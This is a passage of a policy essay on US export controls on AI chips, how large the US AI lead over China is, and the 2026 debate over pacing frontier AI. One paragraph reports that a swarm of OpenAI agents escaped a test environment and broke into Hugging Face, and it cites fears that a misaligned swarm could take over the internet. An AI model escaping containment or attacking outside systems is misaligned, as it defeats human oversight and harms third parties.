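When this limit took effect, it differed little from the sliding scale. Nvidia was about to ship the A100's successor, the H100, which scores nearly 16,000, so the limit was already about a generation behind the best chip. But unlike the sliding scale, the limit had no schedule for rising. The H100 scores about 3.3 times the limit, and the later B200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, scores about 36,000, or 7.5 times the limit.

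The rules similarly restricted equipment for making logic chips at 14 or 16 nanometres and below (smaller numbers mean newer processes). Shortly before the rules came out, Rhodium Group's *Running Target* inferred that the White House wanted to freeze China at 14 nanometres instead of letting the limit keep pace with innovation. SMIC, a large Chinese chipmaker, could already produce at that level.

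Nvidia soon designed a version of the A100 for China with the same processing power but slower connections to other chips, which made it legal to sell. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that officials had put too much weight on connection speed and underestimated how far a buyer could get by using more of the weaker chips. In October 2023 the government dropped the connection test, as Access Partnership's *Biden Administration expands semiconductor export restrictions* explains. It added a test of processing power relative to chip area, so that designers could not get round the limit by splitting a large chip into small ones. An expert at the Center for a New American Security wrote that controls would "remain a moving target" (CNAS (2023)), though they were now being tightened rather than loosened as in the 1990s.

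### Reasons and objections

Sullivan's main reason was that computing technologies are "force multipliers", which improve everything from medicines to weapons. A lead in one type of missile helps only with what that missile does, but a lead in chips helps with many things at once, including designing better chips. Sullivan also said that rivals had exploited American complacency and were getting better at acquiring technology illicitly, and that China was willing to devote "nearly limitless resources" to overtaking the United States. These concerns are close to Bucy's point that leads are perishable. If a two-generation lead tends to shrink, aiming for a larger one is a reasonable way to be sure of keeping two generations.

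Another reason was that the government could not deny chips to the Chinese military while still selling them to other Chinese buyers. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* cites China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which is meant to make the best commercial AI available to the armed forces. If any Chinese buyer might pass on a chip or what it produces, a promise of civilian use gives little assurance. The Bucy task force had also distrusted such promises.

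William Reinsch, a trade specialist, objected in CSIS's *Schrödinger's Cat Emerges from the Bag* that Sullivan had ignored the cost to American technology companies. They use export revenue to pay for the research that keeps them ahead, so a control that extends the lead today may shorten it later. This is a serious problem for a standard that aims at the largest lead without specifying when the lead should be largest.

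Rhodium Group identified several untested assumptions behind the American export controls. Allies would have to accept the rules, although European governments might not want to single out China. Foreign suppliers would have to keep using American parts instead of replacing them to escape the controls. And China would have to struggle to get around the controls, even though they gave it a much stronger reason to build its own industry.

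In September 2023 the Chinese company Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, well beyond the level at which the controls were supposed to hold China. SMIC was reportedly already producing chips below 10 nanometres before October 2022, so the processor is better evidence that the equipment controls leaked than that they backfired by spurring China on.

### Selling the H200

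Since 2025 the government has moved in both directions.

| Date | Change | Effect on Chinese access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | Government halts sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip designed for China | Less |
| July 2025 | Government allows H20 sales again | More |
| January 2026 | Officials review sales of the H200 and similar chips case by case | More |
| November 2026 | Overseas data centres need a licence to supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power | Less |

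The reversal on the H20 took three months, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. The H200 decision was more important because the H200 has the same processing score as the H100, with more memory, and is over six times as powerful as the H20. According to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), President Trump announced the decision on 8 December 2025, and the United States would collect a 25% tariff as the chips passed through the country for testing.

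The Commerce Department's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) ends the presumption that officials will refuse exports to China for chips with a performance score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The exporter must show that American customers won't have to wait longer for chips, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips being exported. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to customers in the United States.

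This last condition limits China's total computing power more tightly than its share of any one chip. If American customers buy a million H200s and a million Blackwells, each worth about two H200s, China could buy 500,000 H200s. The Americans would get twice as many H200s as China, but about six times as much computing power from these purchases.

On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security moved to restrict the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre they know will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters also need licences for five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore,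 where officials see a high risk of diversion. The bureau also formally rescinded a Biden-era rule from January 2025 that had extended licensing worldwide but had never been enforced.

The November rule changes the measure from chips that cross the Chinese border to computing power that Chinese companies can use. The new measure is better, since a model trained in Malaysia is no less capable than one trained in Shanghai. Parrack's case for slowing AI development also depends on a lead measured this way.

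### A lower margin or another measure?

The H200 decision looks like a retreat from Sullivan's standard. One explanation is that the government lowered its required margin. The bureau wrote that its conditions should ensure China's computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". Taken literally, that sets the required margin, *M*, at zero, although officials also cited the need for American "technological superiority" in the same rule.

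The other explanation is that officials started to measure leadership by market share. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, said that H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (Bureau of Industry and Security). *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had long argued that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". The argument is that Chinese developers who build on American chips will keep depending on them, and Huawei will lose the customers it needs to improve. By this measure, a sale adds to the lead, and *c* is negative.

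The same sale can make the United States look stronger or weaker, depending on which measure is used. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* warns that H200 sales give China more high-end chips than it would otherwise have, and so help it develop better AI models. American companies could gain customers from these sales while American AI developers lose some of their advantage.

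Market share seems to have been a reason for accepting a smaller lead in computing power, but it did not replace that lead as the measure of success. A government that cared only about market share would sell China whatever chips could beat Huawei's, including Blackwells, and would not cap the number or tax the sales. The Trump administration instead held back the best chips and limited the supply of the next best.

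Trump came close to restoring the sliding scale on 19 November 2026, when he said that Nvidia could sell Blackwells to China in two or three years "because they'll have something else", according to *Trump says Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips to China in three years* (2026). This would require a lead of at least one generation, perhaps less than the "couple" that Sullivan had rejected as too few. The score at which officials would normally refuse a chip for China also rose from 4,800 to 21,000 between October 2022 and January 2026, doubling about every 18 months. That is nearly as fast as the computer limits rose in the 1990s, although computers below those limits could be sold without an individual licence, and chips below the new limit still need one.

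During the missile gap, Convair stood to sell more missiles if officials thought the country was behind, but Nvidia stood to sell more chips if they thought it was safely ahead. Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) recounts that Huang lobbied for months before the January rule. An industry can therefore push the required lead down as well as up, depending on who its customers are.

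China may not want the chips. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips there in the quarter to 25 October 2026, but then stopped shipping them. The company gave no reason, though Beijing had been restricting imports. If Chinese leaders prefer to build up their own suppliers, the market-share argument for selling is much weaker, and so is the fear that sales will quickly close the gap in computing power.

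Congress may also take some of the decision away from the president. The AI Overwatch Act, which would let Congress block sales of advanced chips to China, has reached the negotiations over the annual defence bill, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Says Nvidia Could Sell Blackwell Chips to China* (2026). Trump's promise may not bind anyone, because his term ends in January 2029 and another president may be deciding how large a lead the US needs by the time the Blackwell is old enough to sell.

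## How large the US lead over China in AI is

At a Harvard forum on 5 October 2026, Jake Sullivan, who in 2022 had called for the largest possible lead in chips, estimated that the United States was about six months ahead of China in the most advanced AI. Ylli Bajraktari, who runs a think tank on American technological competitiveness, agreed that it was ahead but described the race as increasingly "neck and neck", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). Most 2026 estimates that compare the two countries' models put the lead between six weeks and eight months. Comparing their chips can make it look several times longer.

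### Months behind on tests

To express the lead in months, testers give American and Chinese models the same tasks, find the American model that did about as well as the best Chinese one, and count the months between their release dates. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), combines many tests into one score by treating models like students sitting an exam. Each model has an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and the chance that the model solves the task is

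*P* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*)).

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results.

In May 2026 CAISI (2026) reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best Chinese model it had tested, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. On the tests DeepSeek itself published, V4 Pro matched American models that were two months old.

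The difference came from the choice of tests. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On an unpublished CAISI test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or by accident, so unpublished tests are probably a better measure of ability. *How far behind are open models?* finds the same pattern across 17 tests of open-weight models, which anyone can download. These models, which include many of the best Chinese ones, were 8 to 10 months behind on private tests but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones.

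The gap then seems to have narrowed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) finds a Chinese model from June 2026 level with an American model from the previous December, which puts it six months behind. In cyber skills it was only four months behind. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) puts the gap in cyber skills at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

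On 16 July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and the next day Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared that America's "commanding lead in advanced AI is gone". K3 had beaten the best American models in a test of web design and cost much less to use. But *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) showed that the size of the lead depended heavily on the index used. K3 was about 1.5 months behind on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that gives most weight to coding and office-style tasks, and about five months behind on an index from the research organisation Epoch AI that adjusts for each test's difficulty.

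A week after the release, the British and American institutes published their own results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On average, K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. Given 41 known software flaws to exploit, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so in about 20 cases. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that K3 had dropped from third to ninth in Artificial Analysis's ranking by September. The US lead had narrowed, but a day of testing could not support the headline that it had been erased.

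Even a good index measures the lead with a wide margin of error. Epoch AI found that the leading models had gained about 14 points a year on its index since September 2024. The pace was probably faster in early 2026, because Epoch AI put open-weight models 8 points and four months behind the leaders, which implies 24 points a year. K3's preliminary score had a 90% range of 4.3 points, or two to four months of progress at these rates, and K3 was only about five months behind.

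These figures are all backward-looking: they measure how long ago the United States had what China has now. A government considering a pause needs to know how long China would take to reach the best American model. scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic launched it in April 2026, with a range of roughly 9 to 14 months. The 11-month gap is about twice the backward-looking one.

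Percentages are harder to interpret. The Next Web (2026) reports a finding from Stanford University's AI Index that the best American model was less than 3% ahead in March 2026. The figure comes from a site where users vote for the better of two answers, and the scores were 1,503 and 1,464. The zero point of such a scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 to every score would cut the gap from 2.7% to 1.6% without changing anything about the models. Under the standard formula for such ratings, a 39-point lead means that users prefer the American model's answer

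1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) = 56% of the time.

### Four percent or forty

Sullivan attributed the American lead largely to chips. China makes only about 4% as many as Nvidia, he said, but smuggling and remote access bring its effective share closer to 40%.

The lower figure agrees with Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which puts the computing power of the chips Huawei will make in 2026 at under 4% of Nvidia's. Huawei's main shortage is of fast memory. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if it used only Chinese-made memory, and that smuggling in ten times as much memory as China makes would raise it to only about 11%. Chinese companies look much stronger when chips are counted instead of computing power. They made 41% of the AI chips sold in China in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*, but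 most of those chips were much weaker than Nvidia's best, which could not legally be sold there.

The higher figure depends on things that are much harder to count. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up four sources of Chinese computing power, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip:

- about 1,026,000 rented abroad
- about 904,000 made in China
- about 460,000 bought legally
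- about 452,000 smuggled

The total is about 2.8 million, or 14% of the world's supply, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A second estimate, based on what Chinese companies need to train and run their models, also came to about 2.8 million. If the United States could use all the rest, its advantage would be about six to one, with a range of three to one to ten to one. Parrack's nine to one is near the top of that range.

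Now suppose that someone wanted to turn Sullivan's two percentages into a lead in time. At 4% the United States has 25 times as much computing power as China, and at 40% it has 2.5 times as much. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025. If both countries' stocks keep tripling every year, China will reach today's American level after

log 25 / log 3 = 2.9 years, or log 2.5 / log 3 = 0.8 years.

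The lead is then either 10 or 35 months. The tenfold range in chips makes the lead uncertain by 25 months, more than four times the lead Sullivan was trying to explain.

The two percentages also measure different things. The 40% is closer to what Chinese companies can use now, and the 4% is closer to what they would have if the United States could stop the smuggling and renting. It is unclear how Sullivan arrived at 40%. ChinaTalk estimates that the other sources raise China's total to about three times its own production, less than the tenfold difference between 4% and 40%, although its estimate covers chips accumulated over several years.

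Tests suggest that the US lead is about six months, shorter than either the 35-month or the 10-month figure. Chinese companies get better models from their chips than their computing power alone would suggest. One possible reason is that much of the world's AI computing power is not used by the leading AI companies, so a country's total is only a rough indication of how much is available to train any one model.

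The table lists the main estimates, starting with the newest. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) is the source of the first, and cites export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). The 3% figure comes from the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence, as reported in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

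| Date | Measure | Result | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2026 | How far Chinese models may fall behind | Up to 9 months | Ahmed |
| October 2026 | Sullivan's judgement | About 6 months | The Harvard Crimson |
| October 2026 | Gap in test performance | About 3%, down from 9% in May | China Daily |
| October 2026 | Where the AI computing power added since 2022 is located | 72% in the US, about 10% in China | Epoch AI |
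| September 2026 | Huawei's 2026 output of computing power | Under 4% of Nvidia's | Epoch AI |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 on Artificial Analysis's index | About 1.5 months behind | scaling01 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 on Epoch's index | About 5 months behind | scaling01 |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on government tests | About 6 months behind, 4 in cyber | CAISI |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro on government tests | About 8 months behind | CAISI |
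| 2026 | Computing power available to China | 2.8 million H100-equivalents (1.8 to 4.8 million) | ChinaTalk |
| Most of 2025 | Open-weight models on cyber tests | 6 to 10 months behind | UK AISI |
| 2023 to 2025 | Chinese models on Epoch's index | 7 months behind on average (4 to 14) | Epoch AI |

Sullivan and Bajraktari may disagree less than it seems. scaling01 notes that the length of the software tasks AI can complete has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, a model only six months ahead can handle tasks about 2.8 times as long, so a short lead in time can be a large advantage in ability. Bajraktari was also considering a different measure, the rapid worldwide spread of cheap Chinese open-weight models, which he compared to what China had done with 5G networks, drones and solar panels.

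### What outsiders cannot see

AI companies use their best models internally before they release them. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the launch. If American companies hold models back for longer than Chinese ones do, comparing release dates understates the American lead. scaling01 thinks that more thorough safety testing in the United States could account for about a month of that difference. A strong unreleased Chinese model would make the American lead look larger than it is.

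Secret advances in algorithms affect the two kinds of estimate differently. If Chinese researchers find ways to train better models with fewer chips, a lead measured in chips will look too large. The improvement will show up in test results only after a model that uses it comes out. An American advance that has not yet reached a public model makes the lead look too small on any measure.

Distillation can make the American lead look smaller or larger than it is. Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese companies of using millions of exchanges with its models as training data. A distilled model may do well on the tasks its developers copied and poorly on others, so a few popular tests would make the lead look too small. The Decoder suggests that this may be why Moonshot's K3 was strong at coding but weak at cyberattacks. That is plausible but far from proven, since Moonshot may have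 put more effort into coding, and followers often improve quickly because the leader has shown them what works. But if distillation works well, a lead measured in chips looks too large, because a Chinese company can acquire some of what American chips produced without having the chips.

Theft of a complete American model would be more serious, because a Chinese company or agency could keep it secret, and every public estimate of the lead would then be too large. A secret Chinese state project would have the same effect, while a secret American one would make the lead look smaller than it is. Chip estimates are too rough to rule such projects out. A project with 300,000 H100-equivalents would use about a tenth of China's computing power by ChinaTalk's central estimate, and the upper end of ChinaTalk's range is 2 million H100-equivalents above that estimate.

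Theft and state projects aside, tests probably understate the American lead somewhat, and chip counts overstate it. This would help explain why the two kinds of estimate are so far apart.

### Better evidence than in the 1950s?

| | Soviet bombers and missiles, 1955–1961 | Chinese AI, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance | Analysts watched fly-pasts and tracked test flights from a distance | Testers can download many of the best models and run them |
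| Numbers | Aircraft and satellites could eventually photograph airfields and launch sites | Smuggled and rented chips are very hard to count |
| The rival's claims | Khrushchev's boasts took years to disprove | Outsiders can check a developer's test scores within days or weeks |
| Future production | Analysts relied on factory space and guesses about Soviet aims | Analysts rely on memory supplies, company reports and guesses about smuggling |
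| Hidden systems | Possible unseen launch sites | Possible unreleased models and state projects |
| Access to the evidence | A small number of officials | Anyone, for models whose weights are public |

Evidence about performance has improved most. For its assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the model, ran it on its own servers, and repeated two of the developer's tests to check that it had set the model up correctly. American analysts in the 1950s could not test a Soviet Bison bomber this way. The evidence is weaker when a model's weights are not yet public. The two institutes tested K3 before Moonshot released its weights, ran only a selection of tests, and based the model's overall cyber score on one test.

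AI chips can be harder to count than a large Soviet missile force would have been, because smugglers can move them in ordinary freight. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. News of one alleged smuggling plot led ChinaTalk to raise its estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000. Big data centres are easier to study. Epoch AI puts the capacity of Huawei's centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7% of that of the world's largest, in Tennessee.

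Current forecasts have the same weakness as earlier ones. Analysts know a good deal about Huawei's memory shortage, but they don't know how much foreign memory the company will obtain or what China's government plans to do about the shortage.

Corrections now come much faster, however. Eisenhower had to keep the U-2 photographs secret, but in 2026 the public could read the two governments' test results six days after Axios said the American lead was gone.

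### Who gains from a high or low estimate

American AI companies can benefit from the US lead over China looking either small or large. If it looks small, they can argue against rules that would slow them down and for tougher action against distillation. But Axios points out that their high prices and valuations depend on their models being clearly better than those of cheaper Chinese competitors.

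Nvidia benefits when the US lead looks safe, but also when officials think Chinese chips are already so good that export controls achieve little. The belief that Chinese chips are that good also brings customers to Huawei, which expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware (2026).

CAISI also has a stake. It belongs to a government institute that describes its work as helping to "secure and advance American leadership in AI" (CAISI), and its eight-month estimate was among the largest of 2026. A finding that American models are well ahead suits that mission, though an agency that studies foreign AI may also seem more important if the threat is growing. CAISI's methods outweigh concerns about its mission. It chose its tests before it saw the scores, and two months later it published a smaller gap for GLM-5.2.

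Chinese developers win customers and investors by seeming close to the Americans. Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.2, was worth $7 billion when it went public in January 2026 and about $65 billion in July. DeepSeek's two-month figure for the gap was flattering, apparently because the company chose favourable tests. Its results seem to have been accurate, since CAISI got the same score when it repeated one of the tests. The computer scientist Zhang Yaqin put the gap at two to three months in the state-owned China Daily, but other Chinese experts in the same article said China was still behind in advanced chips and original research.

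Sullivan and Bajraktari also have interests at stake. Sullivan helped design the export controls, which look successful if the lead comes mainly from chips. Bajraktari's think tank exists to strengthen American competitiveness, and its work seems more urgent if the race is close. Neither interest is evidence that the six-month figure is right or wrong.

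## Whether the AI lead is large enough to slow down

In 2026 the heads of several leading American AI companies asked to slow down while their country was ahead. The United States led China by around six months on most tests and by years on some measures of computing power. President Trump agreed that the country was ahead but gave that as a reason to carry on.

### The call to slow down

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement warning that AI might soon automate AI research and then improve faster than anyone could understand or control. The statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing down, because competition discouraged every company and country from slowing alone. It did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signers included Amodei and the chief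 scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

That month a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) notes that they did little damage. On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) dates the start of the public argument to that resignation.

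Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* four days later. He wrote that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer because it was doing more of the work of building its successors. The Hugging Face attack had also convinced him that a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned, could cause a catastrophe. He thought such a swarm might be able to take over the whole internet in 6 to 12 months. A slowdown had made little sense to him in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about these dangers from them. He now believed that an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

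His plan had three steps. Anthropic would immediately give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, so that they could check whether it kept its safety commitments. AI companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where competition law prevented this. And the United States and its allies would seek agreements with China. According to Parekh, Amodei thought a ban on using AI for biological weapons was feasible, a speed limit on AI that builds AI (modelled on the SALT missile treaties) was barely possible, and a full pause was unlikely any time soon.

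Bauschard reports that Amodei also tied the pace of AI development to the lead, writing that democracies could slow down only by as much as American companies were ahead of projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. He therefore wanted to keep the lead as large as possible, and asked Washington to stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Jake Sullivan had called for the largest possible lead in 2022 without saying when the country could give any of it up, whereas Amodei was willing to give up all of it for safety.

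That sets *M*, the required margin in the test for holding back, at zero and leaves no allowance for *e*, the error in the estimate. If the lead is probably six months but could be three, companies that slow down by six months might end up three months behind.

By that evening the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with Amodei, and the head of Microsoft soon did too. Jensen Huang, who then ran Nvidia, had publicly opposed slowing down two days earlier.

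Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A company that is ahead gains if everyone slows down equally. Anthropic's description of the US lead also suited each policy it was asking for. In July it urged tighter export controls, arguing that Chinese rivals were closing the gap fast, according to Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*. In September Amodei argued that the United States could keep its lead under coordinated pacing. Both claims can be true if tighter controls would preserve the lead, but then the room to slow down depends on controls that Washington has only partly adopted. The newsletter essay *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* is harsher and compares the company's beliefs about China to religious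 doctrine.

Self-interest explains less about the 1,171 employees, many of whom worked for Anthropic's competitors.

### "Whoever wins AI wins"

Trump answered on 13 September that the United States was leading China and that he wanted "to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins", according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He accepted that there could be guardrails but named none, and complained that "negative forces" were warning about "things that won't happen".

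A leader that insists on keeping its whole lead has set *M* equal to *L*. The test then reads

*L* − *e* − *c* ≥ *L*,

which fails if the estimate is at all uncertain or slowing down costs anything. A larger lead would not help, because *M* would grow with it.

Others in Washington took much the same position. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said in June that the biggest risk in AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). On 13 September, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, wanted "some guardrails". Two days later he said that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves, according to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026). In the press, Leavy (2026) called the slowdown plan "a gift to China".

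A respectable argument against slowing down is that if AI is starting to build better AI, a small lead may grow quickly, and a country that gives up one month now could be much further behind later. But this process is also why Amodei thinks the technology could escape control, so anyone who uses it to justify speed should also take the danger seriously.

Trump and Amodei both think the United States is ahead in AI and must not fall behind. Amodei even cited Bessent in support. They disagree mainly about how dangerous AI is in itself, and so about whether there is any reason to give up part of the lead.

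In early November Trump sounded more flexible. According to Reuters, he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. He probably did not mean this precisely, but taken literally it would allow the country to fall slightly behind, which puts *M* below zero and makes Trump less demanding than Amodei. If he was no longer insisting on the whole lead, officials could at least argue about how much a particular guardrail would reduce it.

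### How Beijing read the proposal

The Chinese government responded to the part of the essay about chips. A foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". The commerce ministry also criticised the essay (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Chinese experts quoted by Qi thought that both the Americans who wanted to slow down and those who refused wanted to contain China.

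Chinese state media have an interest in discrediting export controls, but they did not deny that AI was dangerous. Global Times' *China-US collaboration in AI not an option but an imperative* (2026) argues that all of humanity shares the risks and no country can deal with them alone. The head of China's Ministry of State Security had also called for a faster start on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks.

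Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute said Beijing was bound to ask what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States sought it while restricting China's access to computing power.

Lee's question exposes a conflict between Amodei's two ways of limiting *c*, the ground given up. Export controls slow China against its will, whereas an agreement would slow both countries. China has less reason to sign an agreement while the controls are in place. Anthropic had argued in May that defending the American lead in compute would make China more likely to engage on safety, presumably because China would have less hope of winning. China's response in September is only weak evidence against this, because governments often denounce a proposal in public before bargaining over it.

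Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that month. Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) had suggested that any agreement might be superficial but could lead to something larger. The White House announced steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which would help each side learn what had gone wrong but would not slow either of them. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposed a more ambitious pact, with agreed warning signs and enforceable brakes. It argued that neither country needs to trust the other if each can be confident that the other is also constrained.

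### How much time safety needs

The test for holding back shows how far a leader can afford to slow down. How far it needs to slow down is a separate matter, which depends on how hard the safety problems are and has nothing to do with how close the rival is. Call the delay that safety needs *T*. If China carries on at full speed, a delay of *T* costs the United States the same amount of lead, so it can provide the whole delay alone only if

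*T* ≤ *L* − *e* − *M*.

Amodei's *T* is the extra year or two he hopes to gain. Even if the six-month estimate is exact and the required margin is zero, the United States falls 6 to 18 months short, so something would also have to delay Chinese developers by that much. Amodei's claim that pacing is possible without losing the lead therefore depends on how far controls or agreements can slow China, at least if the lead is measured in months.

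Chinese developers might also slow down without being forced to. *America First*, another newsletter essay, argues that if they depend heavily on following American models, slowing the American companies would probably slow them too. Suppose American companies work at half speed for a year. If China carries on as before, *c* is six months. But if half of China's progress comes from following the Americans, and that half slows down with them, China makes nine months of progress instead of twelve and *c* falls to three. The true share is unknown, and it would probably shrink as the gap closed and left less to copy.

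On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" and instead proposed a law requiring companies to assess the risks of new models, submit to outside testing and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also pace the frontier and prevent AI from building its successors without human involvement. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argued that the United States had other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. A week later, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported that he would support a pause if it was part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. Under such a freeze, *c* would be close to zero.

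The day after the second essay, Lifland replied for the AI Futures Project that Amodei's *T* was far too small. The group does not believe that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI's help. It puts *T* at many years, so it thinks a deal with China is probably necessary. Amodei seemed to think that a domestic slowdown could make the risk very small.

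The group wants a pause before any negotiation, partly to show China that the United States is serious. If the US lead is thought to be six months but might be only three, and the United States does not need to keep any of it, a pause could safely last three months. The SALT talks that Amodei took as a model lasted two and a half years before producing an agreement. China would therefore have to slow down during the negotiations, or the United States would have to resume before they ended. Lifland accepts that the United States might have to resume before the talks end.

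Nobody can yet measure *T*. If Amodei is wrong, the United States could use up its whole lead and still not have safe AI. If Lifland is wrong, the country could hold out for an agreement it did not need, although his plan limits the harm by resuming development if talks fail.

### From compute to research speed

Parrack accepts that pacing is good for safety and asks only whether the lead is large enough to allow it. He measures the lead in compute. *c* and *M* matter much less if *L* is several years.

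An earlier essay, *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, made a similar argument in November 2025. It put the American advantage in compute at ten to one and the cost of safety rules at about 1% to 2%. Even if companies had to give up 2% of their compute, the advantage would still be 9.8 to one. This supports precautions that barely reduce the advantage, but pacing could reduce it much more.

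Parrack starts from an advantage of about nine to one. Several companies share the compute in each country, so the comparison between individual companies is less lopsided, and he gives a leading American one about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. As AI takes over more of the research, a company with more compute can employ more AI researchers and run more experiments at once. Twice the compute does not double the speed, though, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast if both companies' AI is equally capable. That is close to a square-root rule:

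√3.5 ≈ 1.9.

By this rule, the American company could match the Chinese company's speed with 1/3.5, or 29%, of its compute. If it instead used twice as much compute for research as the Chinese company, it would work about 1.4 times as fast (√2) and still have 43% of its compute left for safety, security and serving customers. Its lead would keep growing even though it was working well below its maximum speed.

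Parrack also argues that even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers in the economy and the military, including several AI defenders for every Chinese attacker. If the United States had nine units of compute and China had one, and each spent half a unit on research, the United States would have 8.5 units left to run AI workers and China would have 0.5, a 17-fold difference.

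If a country does research 1.9 times as fast as its rival, its lead should grow by nearly 11 months every year, yet tests during 2026 suggested that it was shrinking. Parrack could reply that compute is only now becoming a substitute for human researchers, and that Chinese companies have kept up by copying. Both replies are plausible, but they make the 1.9 a forecast of the advantage that compute will soon give, and the second also makes the lead depend on stopping the copying.

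Parrack considers three ways the argument could fail. China might pool its compute in one project while American companies stayed separate. Export controls might fail during the slowdown. Or the United States might misjudge the pace and let China pull ahead.

If China pooled its compute, the American lead would shrink but probably not disappear. A leading American company with a quarter of US compute would still have 2.25 times as much as all of China and work 1.5 times as fast. However, much of the compute in both countries is not available to the leading AI companies, and the Chinese government could probably commandeer it more easily than the US government could.

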